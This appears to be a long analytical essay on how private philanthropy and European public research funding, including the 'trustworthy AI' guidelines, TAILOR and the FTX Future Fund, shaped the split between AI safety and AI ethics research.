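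The companies that build AI are creating fortunes much larger than that of Good Ventures, whose assets Observer puts at about $10 billion. Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. According to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, an Associated Press story, its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the listing price. The company also plans to put 5% of its shares, worth about $75 billion at that price, into an Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. Anthropic's 5,300 employees can give too, and the company matches their gifts of equity with more shares, though many employees can't sell or donate most of their holdings until spring 2027.

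The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, has pledged $25 billion to causes that include technical work on AI resilience, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Resilience here means society's ability to withstand harm from AI, so the category only partly overlaps with safety.

Nobody knows how much of this wealth will go to AI safety. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated in May that listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create about $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. If donors gave away a tenth of that each year, they would give $37 billion annually. If 1% of that went to AI safety, it would be $370 million a year, nearly as much as Coefficient's listed AI grants in 2025, and 5% would be more than three times what all the funders together gave that year.

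These estimates may be too high. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told the Associated Press that few technology executives have managed to "empty the safe". Kumar Garg, whose non-profit matches donors with scientific projects, said that spending philanthropic money well is hard. The money also depends on share prices. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, points out that independent scrutiny of the AI companies is coming to depend on how highly investors value them. Donors may give to other causes instead. The US Treasury Secretary has said that at least one Anthropic co-founder will soon donate to Trump Accounts, a savings programme for American children.

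### Whether the new money will spread

The new wealth will almost certainly make the donors more American. Anthropic and OpenAI are both based in San Francisco, and most of their founders and employees live nearby. Rough projections for 2026, based on funders' plans and half-year totals, put philanthropic spending on AI safety at about $1.8 billion. Macroscopic plans to more than triple its giving to $100 million, and the SFF expects to give about $30 million. Together they would supply 7% of the total, down from 12% in 2025.

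Yet the field will probably become less dependent on one funder. On the same projections, Coefficient will spend about $1 billion on AI safety, but its share will fall from 72% to 56%, because Longview is on course to direct about $350 million and the OpenAI Foundation may give about $250 million. Berger said in July that he did not expect Coefficient to play "an overwhelmingly dominant role". This matters because the funding explanation depends partly on a single funder being able to impose its view of the subject. A larger group of funders might disagree about what AI safety is, but funding would still be geographically concentrated if they were all in San Francisco.

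It is harder to predict where the recipients will be. Tax law favours American organisations, because US taxpayers can usually deduct gifts to American charities but not direct gifts to foreign ones. That affects where recipients register more than where they work, since an American charity can pay for research abroad. Personal contacts may matter more. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs an animal welfare charity, told the Associated Press that knowing the advisers who plan donors' giving is perhaps more important than knowing Anthropic employees. An AI safety group in Nairobi or São Paulo is less likely than one in Berkeley to know such advisers or employees.

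New organisations are also drawing people to California. In September 2026, *Open Thread 451* on Astral Codex Ten, a blog popular with effective altruists, announced that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, long a professor in Toronto, was founding a Mathematical AI Safety Institute. The institute wants 10 to 30 mathematicians to move to the Bay Area by January, and up to 100 by September 2027. The same post advertised Coefficient's Project Tailwind, which offers founders of new safety organisations up to $2 million to develop an idea and up to $20 million to build an organisation. A good idea could come from any country, but people who already know researchers they could hire are best placed to build a $20 million organisation quickly.

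### What funders say about giving abroad

Coefficient argues for more funders partly because who pays matters more in policy work than in, say, handing out medicine. People judge a policy group partly by its donors, so a group working on European policy "benefits from having identifiably European funders". This gives an American foundation a legitimate reason to hold back in Europe. It may also limit how far American money can shape European policy debates, which would help explain a weaker split there without attributing it to public funding.

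New European donors could still lead to more American funding. Many of Coefficient's grantees want only a minority of their funding to come from any one source, so a dollar from someone else can allow them to accept about another dollar from Good Ventures. This applies much less to technical research, where few people care who funded a proof or an experiment.

Semafor's Ben Smith asked Berger why Coefficient does not spend more on protecting American democracy. Berger replied that the cause is less neglected, and that many problems in the rest of the world have less civil society and support behind them. He was talking about Coefficient's giving as a whole, which includes large sums for global health. But donors also turned away from AI ethics because they considered it less neglected. If they judged neglect by country as well as by topic, they would give more to AI safety in countries that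 have hardly any.

Rich American donors are willing to send money abroad. Coefficient raised its commitment to GiveWell, which directs money to global health and poverty charities, to $1 billion in July. allAfrica's *Gates Foundation Commits U.S.$1 Billion to Help Build and Deliver Equitable AI* (2026) reports that the Gates Foundation will spend at least $1 billion on AI over two years. It plans to put 40% into education, 40% into health care, 10% into agriculture and 10% into groundwork such as data in neglected languages, with no category for AI safety. Some of the education money will go to American classrooms, but much of the programme is for poorer countries.

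The concentration of safety grants does not come from a general preference for giving at home. Donors may give to American safety organisations because the good applicants are there, but the applicants may be there because donors have spent ten years training and hiring them. The claim that funding caused the split depends on the second explanation, and counting grants by country cannot show which is true.

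Organisations outside the usual funding centres are at a disadvantage because funders have long backed the same groups. BusinessDay's *The money is changing. Africa's institutions should be ready for it*, a Nigerian column prompted by an interview with Berger, argues that funders who take long bets reward institutions that can "hold a steady story across years". A group that started last year can't do that, though a new group in Berkeley can at least rely on the reputation of the people who trained its members.

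Some funders are deliberately trying to spread the money to more countries. In *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, the Astralis Foundation, working with Macroscopic, invites proposals on how countries other than the United States and China could help make AI safe, arguing that AI is more likely to be safe if more democratic countries shape it. The foundation has set aside around $10 million, less than 1% of projected spending on AI safety in 2026, mostly for grants of $100,000 to $2 million. Britain presumably counts as a middle power, so some of the money may well go to London.

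## Public research funding and the undivided label of trustworthy AI

Half of the funding explanation is about governments, and counting private grants does not test that half. The explanation's third claim is that public money outside the United States and Britain kept AI ethics and AI safety together, because officials paid for both under one label, usually "trustworthy AI". The European Union has used that label in its guidelines, research calls and plans for industry. It is much less certain that the label led anyone who studies discrimination to work with anyone who studies the control of advanced AI.

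### How a European call joins subjects

The European Commission awards its collaborative research grants through calls for proposals. For each topic, it describes the problem, the work it wants and the money available. Universities, institutes and companies apply jointly in consortia, normally with members from at least three countries. Independent experts score the proposals on scientific quality, expected impact and the plan for doing the work, and the Commission funds the best ones until the money runs out. Applicants also complete an ethics self-assessment, and since 2021 those who use or develop AI have had to describe how robust their systems will be.

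This procedure can bring together people who would otherwise never have met. If the text mentions fairness, safety and privacy, a consortium with nobody working on fairness will probably lose marks, so its computer scientists look for someone who does. A private foundation that wants research on controlling advanced AI can instead fund the few people it trusts most.

But the experts score a plan in which the consortium splits its project into work packages, each with its own leader, staff and deadlines. One partner can write a report on fairness and another a report on safety, and the project will have delivered what it promised. Applicants therefore have a strong reason to apply together but much less reason to collaborate afterwards.

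European grants also go to existing organisations, which hire doctoral students into departments with their own courses, journals and examiners. A student on a European robustness project will probably earn an ordinary degree in computer science. EA donors, by contrast, paid for fellowships and forums that gave newcomers a place outside those departments. So public funders could have avoided creating a separate safety field by giving the money to universities, whatever label they used.

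### What the guidelines cover

The label got its official meaning from the Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI, a body of 52 people set up in June 2018. The group published draft guidelines that December and a final version in April 2019, after more than 500 comments. According to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), AI is trustworthy if it is lawful, ethical and robust, and it has to meet seven requirements:

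- human agency and oversight
- technical robustness and safety
- privacy and data governance
- transparency
- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness
- societal and environmental well-being
- accountability

Most of this list matches the concerns of AI ethics researchers, and the first two items match those of safety researchers. However, the guidelines use "safety" in its ordinary engineering sense, requiring a fallback plan in case something goes wrong and results that are accurate and reproducible. Oversight is closer to the concerns of AI safety because it includes keeping a human in command, but the guidelines apply it to AI in general, not specifically to systems that might resist being overseen.

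Both communities evidently thought the document concerned them. Shahar Avin and Haydn Belfield, of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, sent in advice on the draft, by their own account on the centre's website. AlgorithmWatch and a group of Swiss researchers also responded, with a comment titled *'Trustworthy AI' is not an appropriate framework*.

### The section on long-term risk

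The expert group (AI HLEG) included a short section called "Potential longer-term concerns" in its December 2018 draft. It covered artificial consciousness, artificial moral agents and general AI that improves itself without supervision. The group wrote that the probability of such things might be very low but the harm could be very high, so Europe should spend money on reducing the uncertainty. A footnote on self-improvement described a worry close to the central problem of AI safety. If a system builds a more powerful successor, which builds another, its goals may change along the way, even if the original designers carefully gave it human values.

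The group also warned readers that the section had been "highly controversial" among its members and that they had not agreed on it. Klöver and Fanta, in *No red lines*, an article that AlgorithmWatch translated from German, report that the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi threatened to withdraw if the concerns stayed in. Klöver and Fanta exaggerate slightly when they say the section disappeared completely, because the final guidelines keep a short paragraph on long-term concerns and a footnote stating that some members considered such risks possible and many others thought them unrealistic.

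The Mainz philosopher Thomas Metzinger was one of the people behind the section. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who writes about catastrophic risk, worked with him on text for the guidelines. In his blog post *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, Häggström (2019) says the effort was unsuccessful and that he shares Metzinger's disappointment with the result.

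This episode is some evidence against the third claim. The Commission appointed the group to write one set of guidelines, and the group adopted one label for them, but its members still argued over whether loss of control was a serious subject. At least two of the people who wanted it left out were ethicists, so the opposition was not just industry playing down the dangers of its products. The members disagreed about how likely loss of control was, as Bristow and colleagues would expect.

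This does not rule out the funding explanation. Jaan Tallinn, who finances one of the largest safety funds, was a member of the group, so the private safety movement had a presence in Brussels. The argument about self-improving AI had also been developed largely by people whom such donors support. A defender of the funding explanation could therefore say that Europe imported the dispute, but the shared label still did not keep it out.

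The group agreed on a single label partly by removing most of the material that ethics and safety people would have disagreed about. The only part of safety left was reliability, which hardly anyone in AI ethics objects to. Europeans applying for money under the new label could easily combine fairness with robustness, but the agreed requirements gave them little reason to mention loss of control.

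### TAILOR

TAILOR is a good place to look for shared work because it was one of the European Union's main projects on trustworthy AI. The Commission selected it in a 2020 call titled "Towards a vibrant European network of AI excellence centres", and it ran from September 2020 to August 2024. According to the web page *TAILOR* by Linköping University, the Swedish university that coordinated the project, it had 54 full partners and a wider network of more than 100 organisations.

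TAILOR's aims appear to treat ethics and safety together. The German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), one of the partners, lists explainability, safety, fairness, liability, reproducibility, privacy and sustainability as dimensions of trustworthy AI that the project would address. The partners would do this with machine learning, optimisation and automated reasoning, which are all technical branches of AI.

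They also set out to bring separate research communities together, but these were communities within computer science. ZHAW's *TAILOR*, the project page of a Swiss university of applied sciences, describes European research as fragmented into "mostly-disjoint communities" and gives machine reasoning, machine learning and optimisation as examples. Helping these communities cooperate is a sensible use of public money, but a specialist in any of these fields could spend four years in the network without meeting anyone from AI ethics or anyone worried about loss of control.

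Ethics came into the TAILOR project partly through existing guidelines. A page in the project's online handbook, *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI by High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence*, explains the 2019 guidelines and calls them influential. Researchers can use the page to check their work against ethical principles, which is useful, but an ethicist on the team could also object to the choice of problem.

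TAILOR's partners did plan ways to encourage closer cooperation, including a basic research programme, a fund for reaching the wider AI community, research exchanges and joint supervision of doctoral students. Joint supervision is the most promising. A student with one supervisor who studies discrimination and another who studies how systems fail under attack would have to satisfy both, and would probably write papers that cite both literatures. Other parts of the project were more conventional, such as a separate work package on cooperation with industry, which DFKI led.

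None of this shows how often fairness and safety researchers in TAILOR worked together. European rules require researchers to acknowledge their grant by number, and TAILOR's was 952215. Someone could search for papers with that number, sort them with the term lists that Roytburg and Miller used, and count the researchers who appear on both the fairness and the safety papers. This would take perhaps a week. The result would be informative only if compared with papers by similar European researchers who had no such grant.

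TAILOR's funding has also ended. *Paving the way for AI we can trust*, an article in CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, describes a TAILOR roadmap for 2022 to 2030, but the roadmap doesn't fund salaries. A four-year network competes poorly with a donor who has supported the same organisations for a decade. A young researcher who wanted a career in trustworthy AI in 2024 would most likely have looked for a job in a computer science department, a law faculty or a company.

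### The German programme

Germany's government set up the Learning Systems Platform to advise on AI, and one of its working groups covers IT security, privacy, law and ethics together. According to Hirsch-Kreinsen and Krokowski's *Trustworthy AI* (2023), the group holds that learning systems take over tasks from people but have no legal personality and cannot judge their own decisions morally, so ethical requirements have to apply to the people who program and use them. The group also wants legal and ethical rules that would allow authorities to certify AI systems.

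This is shared work in one sense, since people from several disciplines had to agree on a text. But they were advising on rules, and a committee can do that without changing what any of its members study.

Hirsch-Kreinsen and Krokowski, sociologists at Dortmund, also looked for cooperation in research and development. Between October 2021 and March 2022 they interviewed 16 AI experts from Germany, some of them more than once. They conclude that teams of software developers and ethics specialists are indispensable, but hardly any exist. One interviewee described AI research as a business of start-ups and large companies that want to earn money, where ethics "comes from the outside".

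The sample was only sixteen people, most of them AI scientists, including four retired pioneers of the field. Ethicists might have described the situation differently. The interviewees also described a gap between ethics and software development, not between ethics and AI safety. Still, if years of official enthusiasm for trustworthy AI did not put ethicists and ordinary developers on the same teams, it probably did not put ethicists on teams with the far fewer Germans who work on loss of control.

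The two sociologists' own study fits the pattern. It was part of a framework project on AI, people and society, which a social research institute in Munich coordinated. The federal research ministry funded the project, so it did support research on the social effects of AI, but in this case through a project for social scientists.

European and German officials hoped that the label "trustworthy" would distinguish their AI from American and Chinese products and help European companies that were behind in the technology. The European Commission planned to spend €9.2 billion on its Digital Europe programme, which covers all kinds of digital technology, and it treated the ethics guidelines as part of the same effort. In a 2022 report, the expert commission that advises the German government on research complained that the country was far behind in AI. It discussed data protection and IT security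 but never mentioned trustworthy or ethical AI, which suggests that the label mattered less to people whose job was to assess Germany's technology.

A label chosen to sell products will favour the problems that customers and regulators ask about. A hospital buying diagnostic software wants to know whether the software is accurate, protects patients' privacy and treats them fairly. The hospital has no reason to ask how the supplier would control an AI system that improves itself.

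Hirsch-Kreinsen and Krokowski still think that the debate has made people much more aware of the legal and ethical problems, and that the European approach "undoubtedly goes further" than the American or Chinese one. Some companies also told researchers they wanted clear rules, because known standards make a market easier to invest in.

### Is the label empty?

Metzinger made the harshest criticism from inside the group. In an extract from his 2019 newspaper article, which the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre published as *Expert commentary*, he calls trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense" because only people can be trustworthy. He argues that robust AI would only make a dishonest company better at behaving dishonestly. He sees the label as a way to develop markets, with ethical debate as decoration for an investment strategy, and complains that the guidelines ignore long-term risks.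 Yet he considers them the best in the world and says neither the United States nor China has anything comparable.

Metzinger's main complaint was about "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should rule out. The group had asked him and Urs Bergmann, an algorithm developer at the online retailer Zalando, to draw them up. After several workshops they proposed limits on autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens by the state, automatic identification by face recognition, and AI that pretends to be human. By March 2019, when Metzinger (2019) presented slides at the European Parliament, no non-negotiable limits were left, and he called the guidelines "strongly industry-dominated". Klöver and Fanta count 26 group members from companies and their lobby groups, half the total, and only four experts in ethics.

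The legal scholar Nathalie Smuha replied that the Commission had never given the group the power to write binding rules, which was a job for later legislation. She has a good case. The EU's AI Act bans government-run social scoring, so at least one of Metzinger's red lines became law. But some members had lost patience by 2020, when *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics* appeared in Tagesspiegel Background, two months after the Commission's White Paper on AI. In it, two of the group's ethicists wrote that the Commission had failed to listen to its own experts.

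Stamboliev and Christiaens (2024), in *How empty is Trustworthy AI?*, agree that the term is vague, but they think the vagueness is useful. They borrow the political theorist Ernesto Laclau's idea of an "empty signifier", a word whose meaning people leave open so that groups with different aims can unite behind it. Their example is "sustainability". Someone who wants investment in energy-saving technology can campaign with someone who wants people to consume less, as long as nobody forces them to define the word. In the same way, lawyers can read "trustworthy" as lawful, ethicists as ethical, and companies' technical experts as robust.

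One group usually leads such a coalition, and Stamboliev and Christiaens argue that here it was industry. They give three reasons:

1. The guidelines treat ethics as something that responds to problems after companies have innovated. Not building a system at all is hardly an option.
2. The guidelines discuss conflicts between ethical principles, but not conflicts between ethics and profit. When Amazon's experimental hiring software discriminated against women, for example, the conflict was between fairness and cheap screening of applications.
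3. The checklist for assessing AI addresses managers, so companies would mostly be judging themselves.

The argument rests on a close reading of one document and its companion recommendations, and the two philosophers say that it is partial. A reader might find the second reason stronger than the first, since the guidelines do include a request that companies assess effects on fundamental rights before they develop a system. The philosophers also describe ethics and industry as distinct camps, while admitting that the boundary is blurred in practice.

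Their account implies, though they do not say so, that European officials can hardly have deliberately prevented the split between AI ethics and AI safety. The label was meant to settle a conflict between ethics and business, and the ethics–safety split barely figured in it. The guidelines assign ethics to the ethicists and robustness to the companies' engineers, which leaves no separate place for independent safety researchers.

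The vagueness of "trustworthy" still gives the funding explanation some support. In Europe the word was probably a boundary object, the term Wang uses for "safety" in American policy. Because of it, people with incompatible views worked on the same text for nine months and argued over their differences, though they left most of that argument out of the final version. Ahmed and her colleagues describe an American and British safety community that could train new members without ever having such an argument.

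### American and British public money

The label no longer looks distinctively European when public funders are compared with each other. People who make the third claim usually compare European public funders with American private donors instead. Hirsch-Kreinsen and Krokowski cite a study of American, British and EU policy that found the same leading values, such as transparency and accountability, in all three. They find similar language in the strategies of Canada, India, Brazil and Australia, and in a 2021 Chinese white paper that includes trustworthiness and fairness. President Biden's executive order used "safety" just as broadly. If a broad official label were enough to keep the fields together, they should have stayed together in the United States and Britain too.

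From 2023, the American and British governments also funded safety work as a separate subject, notably through the US National Science Foundation's $20 million programme and Britain's taskforce on the most capable AI models.

The American programme shows that a public call for proposals can divide researchers as easily as unite them. If the call asks only for research on safety, a team gains nothing by including someone who studies discrimination, and may lose marks for straying from the topic. It therefore matters who influences the text. Coefficient paid a quarter of the programme's cost and public money covered the rest, for a subject Coefficient had long supported. The Science Foundation may have wanted such a programme anyway, but private and public money cannot be treated as separate causes here.

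By 2023 the safety field already had its own organisations, forums and training programmes, so the new public money could have reinforced the split but can't have started it. While the field was forming, governments on both sides of the Atlantic mostly spoke of AI in broad terms and gave little attention to loss of control. The United States and Britain differed from continental Europe mainly in having private donors who did give it attention. This fits the funding explanation quite well, but it also means that European governments deserve much less credit than the third claim suggests, because continental Europe had hardly any safety field to keep together with ethics.

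Britain is also an imperfect comparison. It was still a member of the Union when the expert group wrote its guidelines, and for most of the period in which the split took shape, British universities could apply to the same European calls as German ones. If European calls kept the fields together, they should have had some of that effect in Britain.

A broad label makes public spending on safety hard to count. Any total for AI safety will include nearly all of the Science Foundation's $20 million. But a grant to a TAILOR partner might have paid for work on privacy, fairness, robustness or the theory of optimisation, and an analyst would have to read the project's reports to find out which. Leaving such grants out, as the LessWrong total does, understates what Europe spends on safety, while counting everything under the label would include work that nobody intended as safety research.

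## Whether the split came before the money

Public money for AI safety came too late to have started the split, and one objection to the funding explanation is that large private grants did too. If the two fields already had different founders and different questions before either had much money, donors can at most have widened the existing split.

### Two histories

Most of the safety dates below come from *Timeline of AI safety*, a long online chronology, and from Campos and Schiff.

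| Year | AI safety | AI ethics | Private money for safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1987 | | Mitchell Waldrop introduces the term "machine ethics" | |
| 2000 | Singularity Institute opens (later MIRI) | | A few private donors |
| 2003–2005 | Future of Humanity Institute opens | Symposium on machine ethics (2005) | |
| 2014 | Bostrom's *Superintelligence* | | |
| 2015 | OpenAI starts | | Musk gives $10 million to the Future of Life Institute |
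| 2016 | *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* | | Open Philanthropy makes AI risk a focus |
| 2017 | | | Open Philanthropy gives $30 million to OpenAI and $3.75 million to MIRI |
| 2018 | Alignment Forum opens | First FAccT and AIES conferences | |
| 2020 | | Gebru leaves Google | |
| 2021 | Anthropic and the Alignment Research Center start | | Tallinn gives $15–20 million |
| 2022 | | Gebru promotes "slow AI" | FTX Future Fund opens and collapses |
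| 2023 | Pause letter and extinction statement | Ethics researchers criticise the pause letter | |

The Future of Humanity Institute opened in 2003 according to Campos and Schiff, and in 2005 according to the chronology. Both dates are at least ten years before Musk's gift, so the argument doesn't depend on which is right.

The order of events partly supports the objection. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute with Brian and Sabine Atkins eleven years before a group of Oxford academics coined the name "effective altruism", and sixteen years before Open Philanthropy had an AI programme. The institute was set up to bring about advanced AI sooner, but it turned to the risks in 2005, after its staff realised that a superintelligent system might do great harm. Many of the people involved were transhumanists, who look forward to a "post-human" future, and they developed their ideas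 on mailing lists that Bostrom also used.

AI ethics has different origins from AI safety. Campos and Schiff trace it to older work on the ethics of engineering, computing and robots, and to later worries about autonomous weapons, lost jobs and biased algorithms. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026), which criticises AI safety for ignoring harm to Black people, traces AI ethics to studies of discrimination by systems already in use, such as search engines and a health-care algorithm that referred too few Black patients. These origins explain why the two groups were interested in different things, without any need for donors' influence.

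Still, the early vocabulary was less divided than the people using it. Bostrom's 2003 paper describing the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary machine that pursues a harmless-sounding goal with disastrous results, is titled "Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence". In 2013 MIRI listed a 1996 book on the legal, moral and ethical dimensions of AI among earlier work on its own subject.

AI ethics in its present sense also became an organised field late. The FAccT and AIES conferences both began in 2018, two years after Open Philanthropy's AI programme. Researchers had studied unfair software before then, but there is little evidence of an earlier community inside AI research. *On Quantifying and Understanding the Role of Ethics in AI Research* (2018) counts ethics-related words in the titles of papers at leading AI conferences. It finds growing interest at two general conferences (AAAI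 and IJCAI) and no clear trend at two machine learning ones (NIPS, now NeurIPS, and ICML). Title words are a crude measure, since many papers on unfair lending or policing software would not have "ethics" in the title.

The objection is right that the questions were different by 2005, but it is weaker about the communities. When large sums reached AI safety in 2015 and 2016, AI ethics was only beginning to build its own institutions, and the two fields could perhaps still have developed together.

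### What the early donors paid for

A defender of the funding explanation can also reply that AI safety had private money almost from the start. Peter Thiel, a Silicon Valley investor, was MIRI's lead donor, and Jaan Tallinn supported the early field. Yudkowsky introduced Thiel to two founders of DeepMind, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, and Thiel became the company's first investor. On this account, effective altruists took over a field that Silicon Valley money had already sustained outside the universities.

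These small sums from a few donors may have had more effect per dollar than any later funding, because they paid for a vocabulary that people who joined the field on large grants in 2017 then learned. Campos and Schiff point out that safety researchers still use concepts that MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute emphasised, such as "alignment" and "corrigibility" (roughly, a system's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off).

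Yudkowsky seems to have held his views before he had rich backers, which weakens this reply. Thiel may have chosen MIRI because he already found its ideas interesting. If so, his money helped the institute grow and last but did not determine what it worked on. Early private funding is equally consistent with donors causing the split and with donors backing one side of a split that already existed.

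Large grants, then, can't have caused the difference in subject, though they may have caused the difference in scale and institutions. Open Philanthropy's three biggest grants in the chronology for 2017 to 2019 totaled almost $89 million. They went to OpenAI, MIRI and Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which received $55 million over five years.

This spending had little visible effect on the main academic conferences. Silva used a language model to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics by their titles and abstracts. Of the papers from 2020, 34 were mainly about AI safety and 318 about AI ethics. Silva's definition of safety is narrow, covering highly capable systems but not ordinary reliability, so the true gap was probably smaller. Even so, safety papers were still rare in these peer-reviewed proceedings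 after four years of substantial funding, as one would expect if donors had mostly built up the field outside the universities.

The dates don't show how much of the field's growth came from donors and how much from technology, though, because AI also progressed rapidly in those years. Campos and Schiff attribute part of the growth to that progress and to the attention that DeepMind and OpenAI attracted. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* came out in the year Open Philanthropy started its programme, too early for the grants to have produced it. Some people who entered AI safety after 2016 would have done so without the funding, because AI had started to look dangerous.

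### When the disagreement turned hostile

Researchers can work on different subjects without being hostile to each other. People who study earthquakes and people who study floods compete for some of the same money, and they mostly get along. So it matters when AI ethics and AI safety researchers started to treat each other as opponents.

They had done so by 2018. Campos and Schiff cite an article that S. D. Baum published that year on "reconciliation between factions" focused on near-term and long-term AI, and nobody tries to reconcile factions that don't exist. Two ethicists on the European Commission's expert group threatened to withdraw over the passage on long-term risk at about the same time. In 2020 Prunkl and Whittlestone argued that the labels "near-term" and "long-term" exaggerated the disagreement. They proposed asking four narrower questions:

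- which AI capabilities to worry about
- whether to study present or future effects
- how much uncertainty to accept
- whether to concentrate on extreme risks or on risks of every size

Two researchers could agree on three of these and still find themselves in different camps because of the fourth.

All of this came after the first large safety grants, so the timing fits the funding explanation. It also fits other explanations, because AI ethics got its own conferences in the same period, and the two groups could hardly have been in conflict before both existed.

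The best-known event of 2020 was Gebru's dispute with Google over the language-model paper she had written with Emily Bender and others. This was not a quarrel between AI ethics and AI safety, and in published accounts, safety donors played no part in it. It became a grievance against AI safety only later, partly because so many safety researchers were close to the companies. But Roytburg and Miller do cite the paper itself for the complaint about diverted money and attention, which they call the distraction argument. They also describe a complaint from the engineering side, the scoping argument, that calls for "justice" or "inclusivity" are often too vague for anyone to build into a system.

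In 2022 Gebru wanted to launch a "slow AI" movement from the Distributed Artificial Intelligence Research Institute, which she had founded. When the pause letter came out the following March, she and other prominent ethics researchers attacked it. Both sides wanted companies to slow down, but they disagreed about why. Roytburg and Miller see the letter's broad support as a sign of common ground, which is fair as far as policy goes. But Gebru evidently thought the letter's emphasis on extinction was reason enough to oppose it.

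Two months later, the Center for AI Safety published a single sentence that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of professors and the heads of the leading AI companies signed it. Ethics researchers who distrusted those companies must have seen their signatures as a reason to distrust the statement. Around the same time, Max Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, answered a question about present dangers such as biometric surveillance by saying that "once we're all extinct, you know, all these other issues cease to even matter". Silva quotes this as an example of how the safety movement ranks other people's problems.

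Donors contributed to these quarrels. Musk's $10 million went to the institute that published the pause letter, and Open Philanthropy had funded the Center for AI Safety. Without philanthropy, neither organisation would have had the staff or the contacts to set off a worldwide news story. But Geoffrey Hinton, who had spent years at Google and had not come up through the donors' fellowships, ranked the dangers in the same order as the people who had. He told Rolling Stone that superintelligent machines were a "more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination".

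The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 probably explains the timing better than money does. Open Philanthropy had been making large grants for six years by then, but the quarrel had stayed mostly among specialists. Once ministers and journalists wanted to know what was dangerous about AI, the two fields were trying to persuade the same audience and gave it different answers. This fits the idea that donors funded two separate groups of experts and publicity then set them against each other.

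### The FTX Future Fund

The collapse of Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund is a partial natural experiment. The Fund brought a great deal of money into AI safety, then disappeared for a reason unrelated to the split between AI safety and AI ethics, the bankruptcy of a cryptocurrency exchange. If donors' money keeps the two fields apart, its sudden loss should have brought them a little closer.

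The FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022. According to its first public update, its main aim for the year was "bold and decisive tests of new funding models". It tested an open call for applications and regranting, in which a funder gives other people budgets to hand out as they see fit. Longterm Wiki's *FTX Future Fund* reports that the Fund made 262 grants totaling $132 million in its first four months, with about $32 million going to AI safety. These figures come from a secondary source, so they are only a rough guide. At that pace the Fund would have given AI safety nearly $100 million a year, more than Open Philanthropy and Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund together gave in 2023.

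Three regrants from July 2022, listed in the dataset *ftx grants*, show some of what the money was for. Ought, a non-profit, got $5 million for an AI research assistant meant to help people supervise AI systems step by step. A summer programme called ML Safety Scholars got $490,000. The Federation of American Scientists got $1 million for a researcher and an assistant to work for three years on AI policy and the immigration of skilled workers. The last grant paid for work at an established policy organisation, so even this fund didn't spend everything on the movement's own institutions.

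FTX filed for bankruptcy in November 2022. The Fund's whole team resigned, saying they believed it could not honour its commitments. According to Longterm Wiki, the Fund left about $160 million in promised grants unpaid across all its causes. If it had also already given out $132 million in four months, it would have promised close to $300 million in its nine-month life. More likely, the two figures overlap, and some of the $132 million was also only promised. If AI safety's share of the unpaid grants was the same as its share of the early ones, about a quarter, the field lost roughly $39 million in promised money, plus whatever the Fund would have given in later years. The field did keep the money from a large 2022 investment in Anthropic led by Bankman-Fried's companies, which Anthropic had already raised when FTX failed.

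Other funders made up part of the loss. The Survival and Flourishing Fund supported Ought in 2023. Tallinn's grants for all causes totalled between $15 million and $20 million in 2021, and his fund gave $30 million to AI safety alone in 2023, so his support rose by at least $10 million. Nobody can say how much of that increase was meant to replace lost funding, because the price of his cryptocurrency also affected his giving.

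The Long-Term Future Fund's payout report, *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), lists 327 grants from the previous sixteen months, averaging just under $40,000. About 130 grants of that size would equal the $5 million for Ought. The fund could support a researcher for a few months but could not replace a donor who paid for whole organisations.

Governments then put money into AI safety. Britain's taskforce alone had a budget several times what the Future Fund had spent on the field. Within a year of the collapse, the total money available for safety work had almost certainly gone up.

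### Whether the split narrowed after 2022

Three sets of researchers have published work that might show a change, but none set out to test the effect of FTX. Roytburg and Miller's figure of 83.1% for collaboration within a field pools all the papers from 2020 to 2025, so it can't show whether the share rose or fell. They could presumably calculate it for each year from their existing data.

Only Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's measure clearly points towards convergence. They used a language model to turn each paper's title and abstract into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They compared two papers by treating their lists as arrows and taking the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For each year, they averaged this cosine over every pair of one ethics paper and one safety paper.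 The average rose over time, mostly because safety papers moved towards the typical ethics paper.

That might mean that safety researchers have begun to work on ethical questions. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh suggest a more mundane possibility, that researchers in both fields now use AI tools to write and so sound more alike. Both fields also now study language models, which would make their abstracts similar even if the researchers don't read each other's work. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe a gradual rise, with no turning point at the end of 2022.

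Silva's yearly counts show little sign of convergence. Safety papers grew from 160 in 2023 to 580 in 2024 and 1,282 in 2025, when they overtook ethics papers. The share that mention any harm to people or social groups, even in one sentence, was 10.6% in 2020–2022 and 11.3% in 2023–2025. Both shares are low partly because Silva's rules usually put a paper about social bias under ethics, but the rules did not change between the two periods. Only 63 of the 2,182 safety papers appeared at the three ethics conferences.

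On the ethics side, the share of papers that appeared at ethics conferences fell from 40% to 32%, so more ethics researchers now publish where safety researchers do. But these conferences have thousands of papers, and two people can easily attend the same one for years without meeting. The new International Association for Safe and Ethical AI is trying more deliberately to bring the fields together, though Roytburg and Miller observe that even its call for papers tends to put safety and ethics in separate tracks.

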